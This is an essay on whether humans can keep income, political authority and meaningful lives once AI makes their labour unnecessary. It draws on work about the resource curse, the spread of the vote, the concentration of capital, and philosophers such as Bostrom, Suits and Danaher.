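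The test takes the task as given, so it leaves out the choice of goals. In the measure that Genewein and colleagues use, each task has its own scoring rule, and a person gets no credit for choosing which task the machine should attempt. Clearing up a misunderstanding does count, if the machine would have scored lower without the help. Some of the interventions at OpenAI probably cleared up misunderstandings in this way.

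The test doesn't measure the choosing of goals, but people may still lose that job to machines. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions. A machine can choose one goal as a means to another, for example by working out that a certain experiment would help to cure a disease. But it can't discover by research alone whether a town would rather have a footbridge or a car park, because that depends on what the residents want. Even if it asked them or predicted their answer, the preference would still be theirs.

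Of the things people might contribute, responsibility depends least on ability. A court can fine an engineer or take away her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives injured people someone to hold to account. If she signs a bridge design that she can't improve, her signature doesn't make the bridge any stronger, but she may still be the only person who can lawfully approve it.

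## Whether people can keep income and authority when their work is not needed

An engineer who contributes nothing to a bridge can keep the job of approving it only while the law reserves that job for a person. An owner's dividend and a citizen's vote also depend on other people continuing to follow the rules. Owners and voters have always lived in societies that needed large numbers of workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it is unclear whether people followed the rules because they believed in them or because breaking them would have done too much damage.

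Being useful has never been enough to secure income or authority. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers but gave them no rights. Workers gain power when they can withhold their work, which takes some freedom and organisation. If machines did all the work, people would have no work to withhold and would need some other source of power.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect people's position to collapse. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten whoever holds power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax gains when citizens earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and run honest courts. Technology companies have done their programmers' laundry because good programmers were hard to replace.

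If AI did the work, the state would get its revenue from AI companies and from the owners of land, energy and chips, so educating a child would bring it no return. Drago and Laine therefore doubt that teaching jobs would survive just because parents want human teachers, since the government would have no incentive to fund the schools. They also expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolts easier to stop.

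Rich countries spend roughly 8% of their output on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. They do so partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. Parents who could still vote a government out could likewise keep schools open, whatever the financial return. To support their argument about schools, Drago and Laine still need to show that people would lose political power as well as economic value, and much of their evidence comes from countries that depend on oil and minerals.

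### What oil states show

The "resource curse" is the claim that natural wealth harms a country's economy or politics. A ruler who sells oil doesn't need to tax his citizens, so he doesn't need to bargain with them. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2018) reports that most published studies fit the idea of a resource curse but that researchers disagree about the mechanism. Some also doubt that the effect exists. Many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil, so comparing them with other countries can mislead. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) followed each country over time and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the weakening of democracy. Andersen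 and Ross disputed this, arguing that oil did more political harm after the 1970s, when governments took control of profits that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, an intelligence curse would depend on whether governments or private companies collected the profits from AI.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any political resource curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democracies, as did Indonesia. They also find signs that oil has recently helped some new democracies survive.

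Those monarchies fit Drago and Laine's argument poorly, because many of their citizens live well. In Qatar, foreigners do almost all private-sector work, while citizens receive state jobs and generous benefits. The citizens have a good income but little authority, and the migrant workers, whom the economy can't do without, have less of both. So a ruler may support people whose labour he hardly needs. But Qatar's citizens are only about a tenth of its population, and the ruler still wants their loyalty.

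Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much a ruler's choices matter. Between 1995 and 2014, each had a single autocrat and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who find that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a state with AI, since the state could detect the threat early and withdraw its concessions once the threat had passed.

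Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. Drago and Laine also suggest, as a warning sign, watching for government revenue that comes to resemble a resource state's. Yet Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third of its own from mining, so that share evidently doesn't determine how people live.

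Norway also still employs most of its adults and taxes their wages. Its success shows that voters can keep control of a huge windfall while the country needs their work, but not that they could keep it once their work is no longer needed.

### Why elites extended the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Promising the poor more money was not enough, because the elites could break that promise once the unrest ended.

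Suppose a revolt would be worth 40 to the workers over the next ten years. The elite offers them 10 now, but it will pay again only in years of unrest, which come one year in five. The workers can expect

10 + 9 × 0.2 × 10 = 28

so they revolt. If they had the vote and used it to secure just 5 a year, they would get 50 and have no reason to revolt. The vote makes the elite's promise believable.

There is some evidence that the threat of revolt helped extend the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies near the farm riots of 1830 gave more support to reformers in the election that led to the Reform Act of 1832. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the British elite wanted a wider vote for its own reasons. In their account, a larger electorate meant politicians could no longer win by doing favours for a few people and had to offer things like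 clean water, which the elite also wanted. Party rivalry mattered too, as the Conservatives extended the vote to many urban workers in 1867 partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. The threat of revolt also does little to explain why women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893.

Governments may also have shared power because they needed soldiers. Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Drago and Laine describe a much older shift, from bronze weapons to iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread more widely. An army of drones could concentrate power again by replacing human soldiers.

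These explanations have different implications for a world that doesn't need human labour. If elites shared power because they feared crowds or needed soldiers, machines could remove both reasons. If they shared it because rival parties wanted supporters, the vote could last as long as parties still had to win elections. All these explanations are mainly about how people gained the vote. Keeping it may be easier, because voters can punish a politician who tries to take it away, but they don't always manage to keep it. In 1890, Mississippi, where Black people were the majority, adopted a constitution that took the vote from nearly all Black men, even though planters still depended on their labour.

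### Aristocrats, samurai and horses

Some groups have lost their function and kept their wealth. Britain's landed aristocrats, who once led its armies and ran its government, lost authority much faster than they lost property. By the early 20th century, the country could manage without them in either role. Cheap American grain had reduced their rents, Parliament had introduced steeper death duties on large estates, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Many families sold land after the First World War, yet the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

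Japan's samurai were a hereditary warrior class, about one person in twenty, and many lived on stipends from their lords. A new government took over paying the stipends and then introduced a conscript army in 1873, which made the warriors unnecessary. In 1876 it forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds, and many could not live on the interest. Thousands rebelled the following year, and the conscripts defeated them.

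The contrast between the aristocrats and the samurai suggests that property is safer than a payment the government can cancel. This favors giving people assets over promising them a basic income, though two cases can't establish a rule, and many French nobles lost their property in the Revolution. People living on a basic income might have more political power than aristocrats or samurai did, because they could be most of the electorate rather than a small minority that a government could offend with little risk. But aristocrats could marry into the industrial families that were replacing them, and people may have no comparable way to join a class of machines.

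People who fear the worst often compare human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Better machines did not create better jobs for them. The comparison is useful against the claim that new technology must create work for whoever it displaces.

But horses owned nothing and couldn't vote, strike or sue. Their owners decided whether to feed and breed them, so a horse received only what its owner thought it was worth. A person with shares in the tractor company would have been in a very different position. The comparison fits someone with no property or political rights much better than it fits an owner or a voter. It would fit everyone if those rights failed, but it isn't evidence that they would. The several million horses in the United States today, kept mostly for leisure and sport, are in much the same position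 as Smith's rabbit.

### Whether capital would concentrate

Even if property rights held, a few people might end up owning nearly everything. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when equipment needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more equipment, its returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can replace workers as well, this effect no longer limits the concentration of wealth.

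Suppose one family saves 90% of its investment income and another saves half. At a 10% return, their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year, and after 50 years the ratio of the first fortune to the second is about 6.5 times its starting value. At the 40% return in Korinek and Suh's simulations, it would be about 520 times its starting value.

The family that saved half would still be about 9,000 times richer than when it began. So if money buys influence, this kind of concentration threatens the family's authority much more than its income. But a family that starts with no wealth gains nothing, however high the return. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to a robot factory's output.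 Small investors are also shut out of many young companies, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Trammell and Patel measure the resulting inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. They think it could reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and employ underused workers.

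The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not approach 100%. It would do so only if machines substituted perfectly for people, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit. Unlimited growth requires machines to stay profitable however many there are, and rapid progress makes this harder by making old machines obsolete. If savers want a 4% return and a machine loses 10% of its value each year, it has to earn 14% a year. If better models halve its value each year, it has to earn 54%. Capital's share might then settle at 60% or 70%, so labour would still matter.

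This is a good objection to treating the extreme case as inevitable. If workers still earned 30% or 40% of all income, they could strike. But Albrecht's evidence that machines don't replace workers easily comes from machines that needed workers to run them, so little of it applies to superintelligence.

Trammell and Patel disagree with Albrecht partly about when to tax capital. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive global tax. Albrecht points out that while people still work with machines, such a tax reduces investment and therefore wages. Governments could wait until wages no longer depend on investment, but by then the largest owners of capital may be powerful enough to block the tax.

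In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains that debates like this one often leave key assumptions unstated. An important assumption is that someone will still enforce ownership.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy than Drago and Laine. They argue that redistribution would become easier while democracy lasted, because nobody would need to reward hard work. They also suggest that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production. If AI gives many people that ability, a government might have to listen to them. They compare this to going to the gym after machines have taken over physical labour, because in both cases people deliberately preserve something that work used to provide. But people who only wanted to destroy things would have this power too, and the state would have a strong reason to take it away from everyone.

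### What current labour data can show

Labour's share of income has fallen in the United States, though AI is not the main reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in businesses outside farming at about 64% for much of the late 20th century and about 57% by the early 2010s, before language models existed. It reached about 54% in late 2025. This measure is lower than labour's share of national income because it counts output differently.

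The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment comes from young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But their update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found little general effect, as had earlier studies. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had hardly changed their pay or hours by 2024. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption across the American labour market.

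These results are compatible, because a large change for a small group may barely affect a national average. The gap for young workers also fits Drago and Laine's prediction of "pyramid replacement". They expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, because that is easier than firing people, and then replace more senior staff as AI improves. But higher interest rates or earlier overhiring in the software industry might explain part of the gap. If pyramid replacement is the cause, the gap should spread to people in their thirties and forties.

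None of this tests what would happen if nobody's work were needed. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until they collapse, so good employment figures today don't rule out a collapse. A steep fall in labour's share of income would show that workers had lost income relative to owners, but not whether voters could still get some of it back.

### Safeguards and how they could fail

| Safeguard | What it relies on | How it could fail |
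|---|---|---|
| Broad capital ownership | People receive profits directly | They sell their shares, or larger owners outgrow them |
| Public fund | The state owns assets and pays citizens | A government cuts the payments or keeps the money |
| Decisions reserved for people | The law bars machines from certain roles | People approve whatever machines recommend |
| Personal AI representatives | Each person has an AI that acts for them | Richer people have better ones, or the supplier controls them |

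Russia tried broad ownership in 1992, when it gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this but also stop a family from raising money in an emergency. Trammell and Patel raise the possibility of a legal limit on how fast people can spend their wealth, because someone who could no longer earn a wage would never recover from spending it all.

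A public fund avoids that problem because citizens can't sell their share. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half. Alaskans could vote him out, but people without effective votes would be in much the same position as the samurai.

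The fund also needs a source of money. Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, so taxing them alone wouldn't pay for much. Taxing machines would raise more, but their owners can build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. If one raises its taxes and she puts all her profits into the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5% return, or about seven months at a 100% return. A country that attracted enough capital this way might outgrow all the others and ignore their sanctions. In Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality?*, Trammell also discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies.

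Drago and Laine want laws that stop AI systems from owning assets, sitting on company boards or serving as senior executives. Such a ban is simple and would be easiest to pass now, while few companies would object. It would keep legal authority with people, but a company could appoint a director who signs whatever its software recommends. Even with the ban, most people would have no income if only a few owned the machines.

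Their longer-term proposal is a personal AI aligned to each user instead of to a company's idea of human values. It would use that person's judgment and local knowledge to earn money for them. This could spread income widely at first. But if everyone can rent an equally good agent, competition will push its earnings down towards the cost of the computing power it uses. To earn more, the user would have to supply something scarce, such as private data or customers' trust, or own the computer the agent runs on.

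A personal AI could also help people use their votes. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes work on AI that supports proxy voting, for example by helping citizens delegate their votes to people with similar views. Someone with no time to study a budget could then still have a say in it. But as decisions became more complicated, she would be less able to check whether her representative, human or machine, was still voting as she would want.

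## Whether a meaningful role requires being needed

Suppose the safeguards worked, and everyone had a secure income and nothing to fear from machines or their owners. A retired teacher used to give her grandson maths lessons, but now an AI teaches him better than she can. Whether she has lost anything depends on what made the lessons worthwhile.

| What made the lessons worthwhile | What she loses |
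|---|---|
| The boy's progress | Her usefulness, since he now learns more without her |
| The difficulty of teaching well | Nothing, if she can find another challenge as hard |
| Her own enjoyment | Nothing, if she enjoys something else as much |
| Their time together | Nothing, unless he comes to prefer the machine's company |
| Having a say in how he grows up | A great deal, if the AI now decides what he learns |

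Most philosophical accounts of life after work start from one of these rows.

### Bostrom's two levels of redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, that Bostrom distinguishes two levels of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, which Bostrom considers relatively superficial because a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could fill the gap.

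Deep redundancy extends to what people do for themselves. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition the body during sleep, and nobody would need to study if a machine could edit knowledge into the brain. Such editing may be a long way off. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that a machine would have to read, interpret and change perhaps trillions of connections without damaging the person's character. Learning may therefore stay worthwhile for longer than most paid work.

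Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he names several values that could survive without them:

- Pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because nobody has yet felt what future technology could offer.
- "Experience texture", meaning something worth enjoying, such as beauty or an understood truth.
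- Artificial purpose, which people create by choosing a goal and limiting how they may reach it, as golfers do.
- Purposes that come from other people. A friend who wants you to write her wedding speech yourself will not be satisfied with a machine's speech, however good.
- "Quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or keeping up a tradition. He compares these to stars, which nobody notices while the sun is up.

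Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds some of the purposes that come from other people gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to save from sadness. Bostrom calls his own simplest case a bit hokey. The wedding speech is more convincing because the friend wants the speech itself, not to give someone a purpose. The grandmother's lessons would likewise still give her a purpose if the boy wanted to learn from her in particular. But Bostrom expects some people to find AI companions very compelling, and he isn't sure that this would be bad. If the boy stopped caring who taught him, the grandmother would lose this purpose too.

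The philosopher Thaddeus Metz sets a stricter condition. As Hammerton describes his theory, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people could not do if all their effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not defend this view against its rivals, or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Metz's condition may also be easier to meet than it looks. If the grandmother's company makes the boy happier, she has produced some value, even though his maths does not improve.

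### Suits and the life of games

Bostrom's artificial purpose resembles the definition of games that the philosopher Bernard Suits set out in a 1978 dialogue led by Aesop's Grasshopper. *The Grasshopper* (2018), a review of the third edition, summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In the full definition, a player pursues a goal by permitted means, under rules that forbid more efficient ones, and accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. For example, a golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there.

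Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need instantly, and concluded that people would have nothing left to do but play games. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), separates "games by design", such as chess, from "games by default". Building a house or doing science would become a game by default once a machine could do it instantly, because anyone who still did it would be choosing the harder way.

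Christopher Yorke, another philosopher, objects that nobody can say which games would hold people's interest forever. With endless time to study, even chess might become dull. Danaher answers that people could keep inventing games that each stay interesting for a while, and that a human player may still be unable to find a solution that a machine can. Freestyle chess, the variant Carlsen played against the World, is one such invented game.

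Suits also had a darker worry that better games would not remove. Some people believe that life is worth living only if they are doing something useful. Suits thought that if they learned all their efforts were games, they might vanish or live under the illusion that their work was still necessary. Research Outreach (2020) calls this a choice between "oblivion or delusion" and describes a way out proposed by the philosopher Deborah Vossen, which is to make full absorption in an activity, or "being in the zone", the goal of life. That would help someone who was bored more than someone who enjoyed every game but still wanted the result to matter to somebody.

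Thomas Hurka argued in *Games and the Good* (2006) that succeeding at something difficult is valuable in itself, even when the goal is trivial. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) also treats difficulty as central. On this view, a climber who reaches the top of Everest has achieved something, although a helicopter could have taken her there. But Hurka ranks a difficult task with a valuable goal above an equally difficult game. If a machine had already made a better vaccine, developing one without a machine's help would still be difficult, but it would no longer help patients.

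### Danaher's retreat from work

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. He is more worried about automation outside work, where it can block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate and dominate them, and turn them into passive recipients of whatever machines provide.

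He considers two ways to limit the damage. People could become cyborgs, which might restore some of their relevance outside work, but he doubts this would be as practical or desirable as it first appears. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people withdraw into worlds that machines sustain, including games. He denies that this means giving up reality, because much of what people now call real is already virtual in his sense. A chess title, for example, is real even though it depends on invented rules.

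Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) answers critics who call a life of games instead of work selfish and impoverished. The charge of selfishness would be strong if people stopped working before everyone was safe and well fed, but it is weak after that. Impoverishment is harder to rule out. In Farsight's *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty argues that people need work partly because it binds communities together. Games can do this too, but people mostly choose whom they play with, while working in a hospital requires strangers to cooperate.

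A little evidence supports Deranty. When the main factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that residents with unlimited free time borrowed about half as many library books as before. But the residents were also poor and lived among people who expected adults to work. Their experience shows that free time alone isn't enough for a good life of leisure, but it doesn't show that a secure population would respond the same way.

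Danaher's solution also does little about domination, one of the five threats he identifies, because whoever ran the machines behind a virtual world could change its rules or shut it down.

### Chess and Go after machine supremacy

Machines have played chess better than people since 1997 and Go since 2016, and both games are still popular. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in late 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025, although many of these accounts are inactive. The New York Times reported that people watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch between March and August 2020, four times as many as in the previous six months. Lockdowns explain part of that jump. Tournaments between chess programs attract much smaller audiences, even though the programs play far better than people.

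Prize money, however, has not kept up with inflation. The 1990 world chess championship match between Kasparov and Karpov had a prize fund of $3 million, worth about $7 million in 2024 prices, while the 2024 match had $2.5 million. A long split over the world title also put off sponsors, so machines may not be the reason. In Go, the winner of the Ing Cup received $400,000 in both 1988 and 2024, although prices more than doubled over that period. Most of that loss in value came before any machine could beat a top Go player.

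Go professionals also made better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman programs appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found this by examining 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association, and Go professionals often peak young, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in 2017 and later won more international titles.

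These games offer some reassurance about being outperformed by machines. An amateur already knew that thousands of people could beat her, so it changed little when a machine could too. Lee lost more because he had spent his life trying to be the best. But neither of them played because other people needed them to. A nurse does her job because patients need her care, so the survival of chess is little evidence of how she would feel if they no longer needed it.

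Chess players also live in a society that still needs people. Most have jobs or studies that structure their week, and those who find chess pointless can do something useful instead. If every activity were a game, nobody would have that alternative. Sponsors' money and much of the respect for clever players come from a world where human intelligence is useful.

The Astral Codex Ten review doubts that sport would keep its appeal even so. If scientists could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after perfect training, a weightlifting contest would hold few surprises. The review is more favorable to Bostrom's passing idea of "utopia-free zones", where nobody would rescue a climber who fell. But someone would have to decide whether such zones should be legal, and whether a dying climber could change her mind. The review suggests that such politics could itself give people a purpose, and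 criticizes Bostrom for barely discussing it.

### Living under a benevolent machine

People could have that purpose only if their decisions still counted. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects to "handover", a vision in which humanity gives a benevolent AI control of its future and lives on in comfort. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she had found that many people there considered this one of the better outcomes. One, who was building AI at a large laboratory, thought it likely and preferred it to everyone dying. Her conversations don't show how common the view is, but some influential people hold it. She quotes Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, as saying he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

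Unlike successionism, handover would keep people alive, but Teslo objects that they would have no part in deciding where their civilisation went. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world or how most of humanity would get to consent to the handover, and she doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. She also finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

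Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, whether or not they use it. A slave with a gentle master may do as he pleases, but only as long as the master allows it. People under an AI that they could not check would be in the same position, even if the AI were perfectly kind.

Someone who favours handover could reply that a machine with stable values is safer than a human master or many elected governments. They could add that one vote among billions has almost no influence, so people would lose almost nothing by giving it up. The reply about safety is serious, particularly if the alternative is war or extinction, and Teslo's objection doesn't prove that people would govern themselves better. The reply about votes is weaker, because a majority of voters can remove a government, whereas no number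 of people could change anything after an irreversible handover.

A referendum would not fully solve the problem of consent either. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom does not entitle a person to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choice. A vote to hand over control permanently would also bind people not yet born. A reversible handover would avoid both problems, provided people kept enough knowledge and practical power to take control back.

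### What people are and feel

Perhaps people don't need to be useful or powerful to matter. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that calling AI "superhuman" devalues human agency and obscures what people care about in being human. AI systems solve some problems faster than people do, but Vallor holds that this doesn't make them more than human, because they feel no pain, joy, fear or love and have no sense of their place in the world. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns only performance, so a machine could meet it and still be, in Vallor's words, "dark inside". Her argument therefore gives no reason to expect that people will keep any particular task.

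It supports moral standing, which means that others have to take a being's interests into account. A patient in a coma has this standing, so doctors may not take his organs to save five other people, but he has no role in running the hospital.

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) accepts that AI may surpass people on almost every measure, but argues that people should remain "the leaders of the universe". His reason is that ethics has to rest on feeling the consequences of one's actions, and only beings with a central nervous system can feel them. He compares an AI that imitates empathy to a psychopath.

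Stewart's comparison with psychopaths counts against him, because psychopaths have central nervous systems. Having one is therefore not enough for good leadership, and Stewart gives little evidence that it is necessary. He asserts that nobody could ever manufacture a central nervous system. If machines did turn out to have feelings, by his argument they would also have a claim to lead.

A more modest argument is more convincing. An adult patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon is a much better judge of the risks, because the life at stake is hers and she can understand the choice. If the same is true of whole populations, people have a claim to govern their own affairs however clever machines become. This argument depends both on Vallor's point that people's lives matter to them and on people's ability to deliberate about how to live. It supports a right to decide, but people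 may still lack the power to enforce that right.

### Which relevance each writer defends

| Writer | Sense of relevance defended | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A life that matters | Pleasure, chosen purposes, other people and quiet values |
| Suits | A life that matters | Games |
| Danaher | A life that matters | Achievement and play, without paid work |
| Metz | Contributing, as part of a life that matters | Producing value in the world |
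| Deranty | Contributing | Work that binds people together |
| Teslo | Authority, and being useful to one another | Self-determination and consent |
| Vallor | A life that matters | Consciousness, feeling and agency |
| Stewart | Authority, and a life that matters | Feeling as the basis of ethics |

None of them relies on earning a living, although Bostrom told Bi that customers might still want a human priest, prostitute or politician.

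Bostrom's and Danaher's views can do without human authority more easily in theory than in practice. A life of games requires land, energy and someone to stop players from cheating with machines. The retired teacher might need a vote to stop somebody from building a data centre on her garden, even though she doesn't need one to enjoy it.
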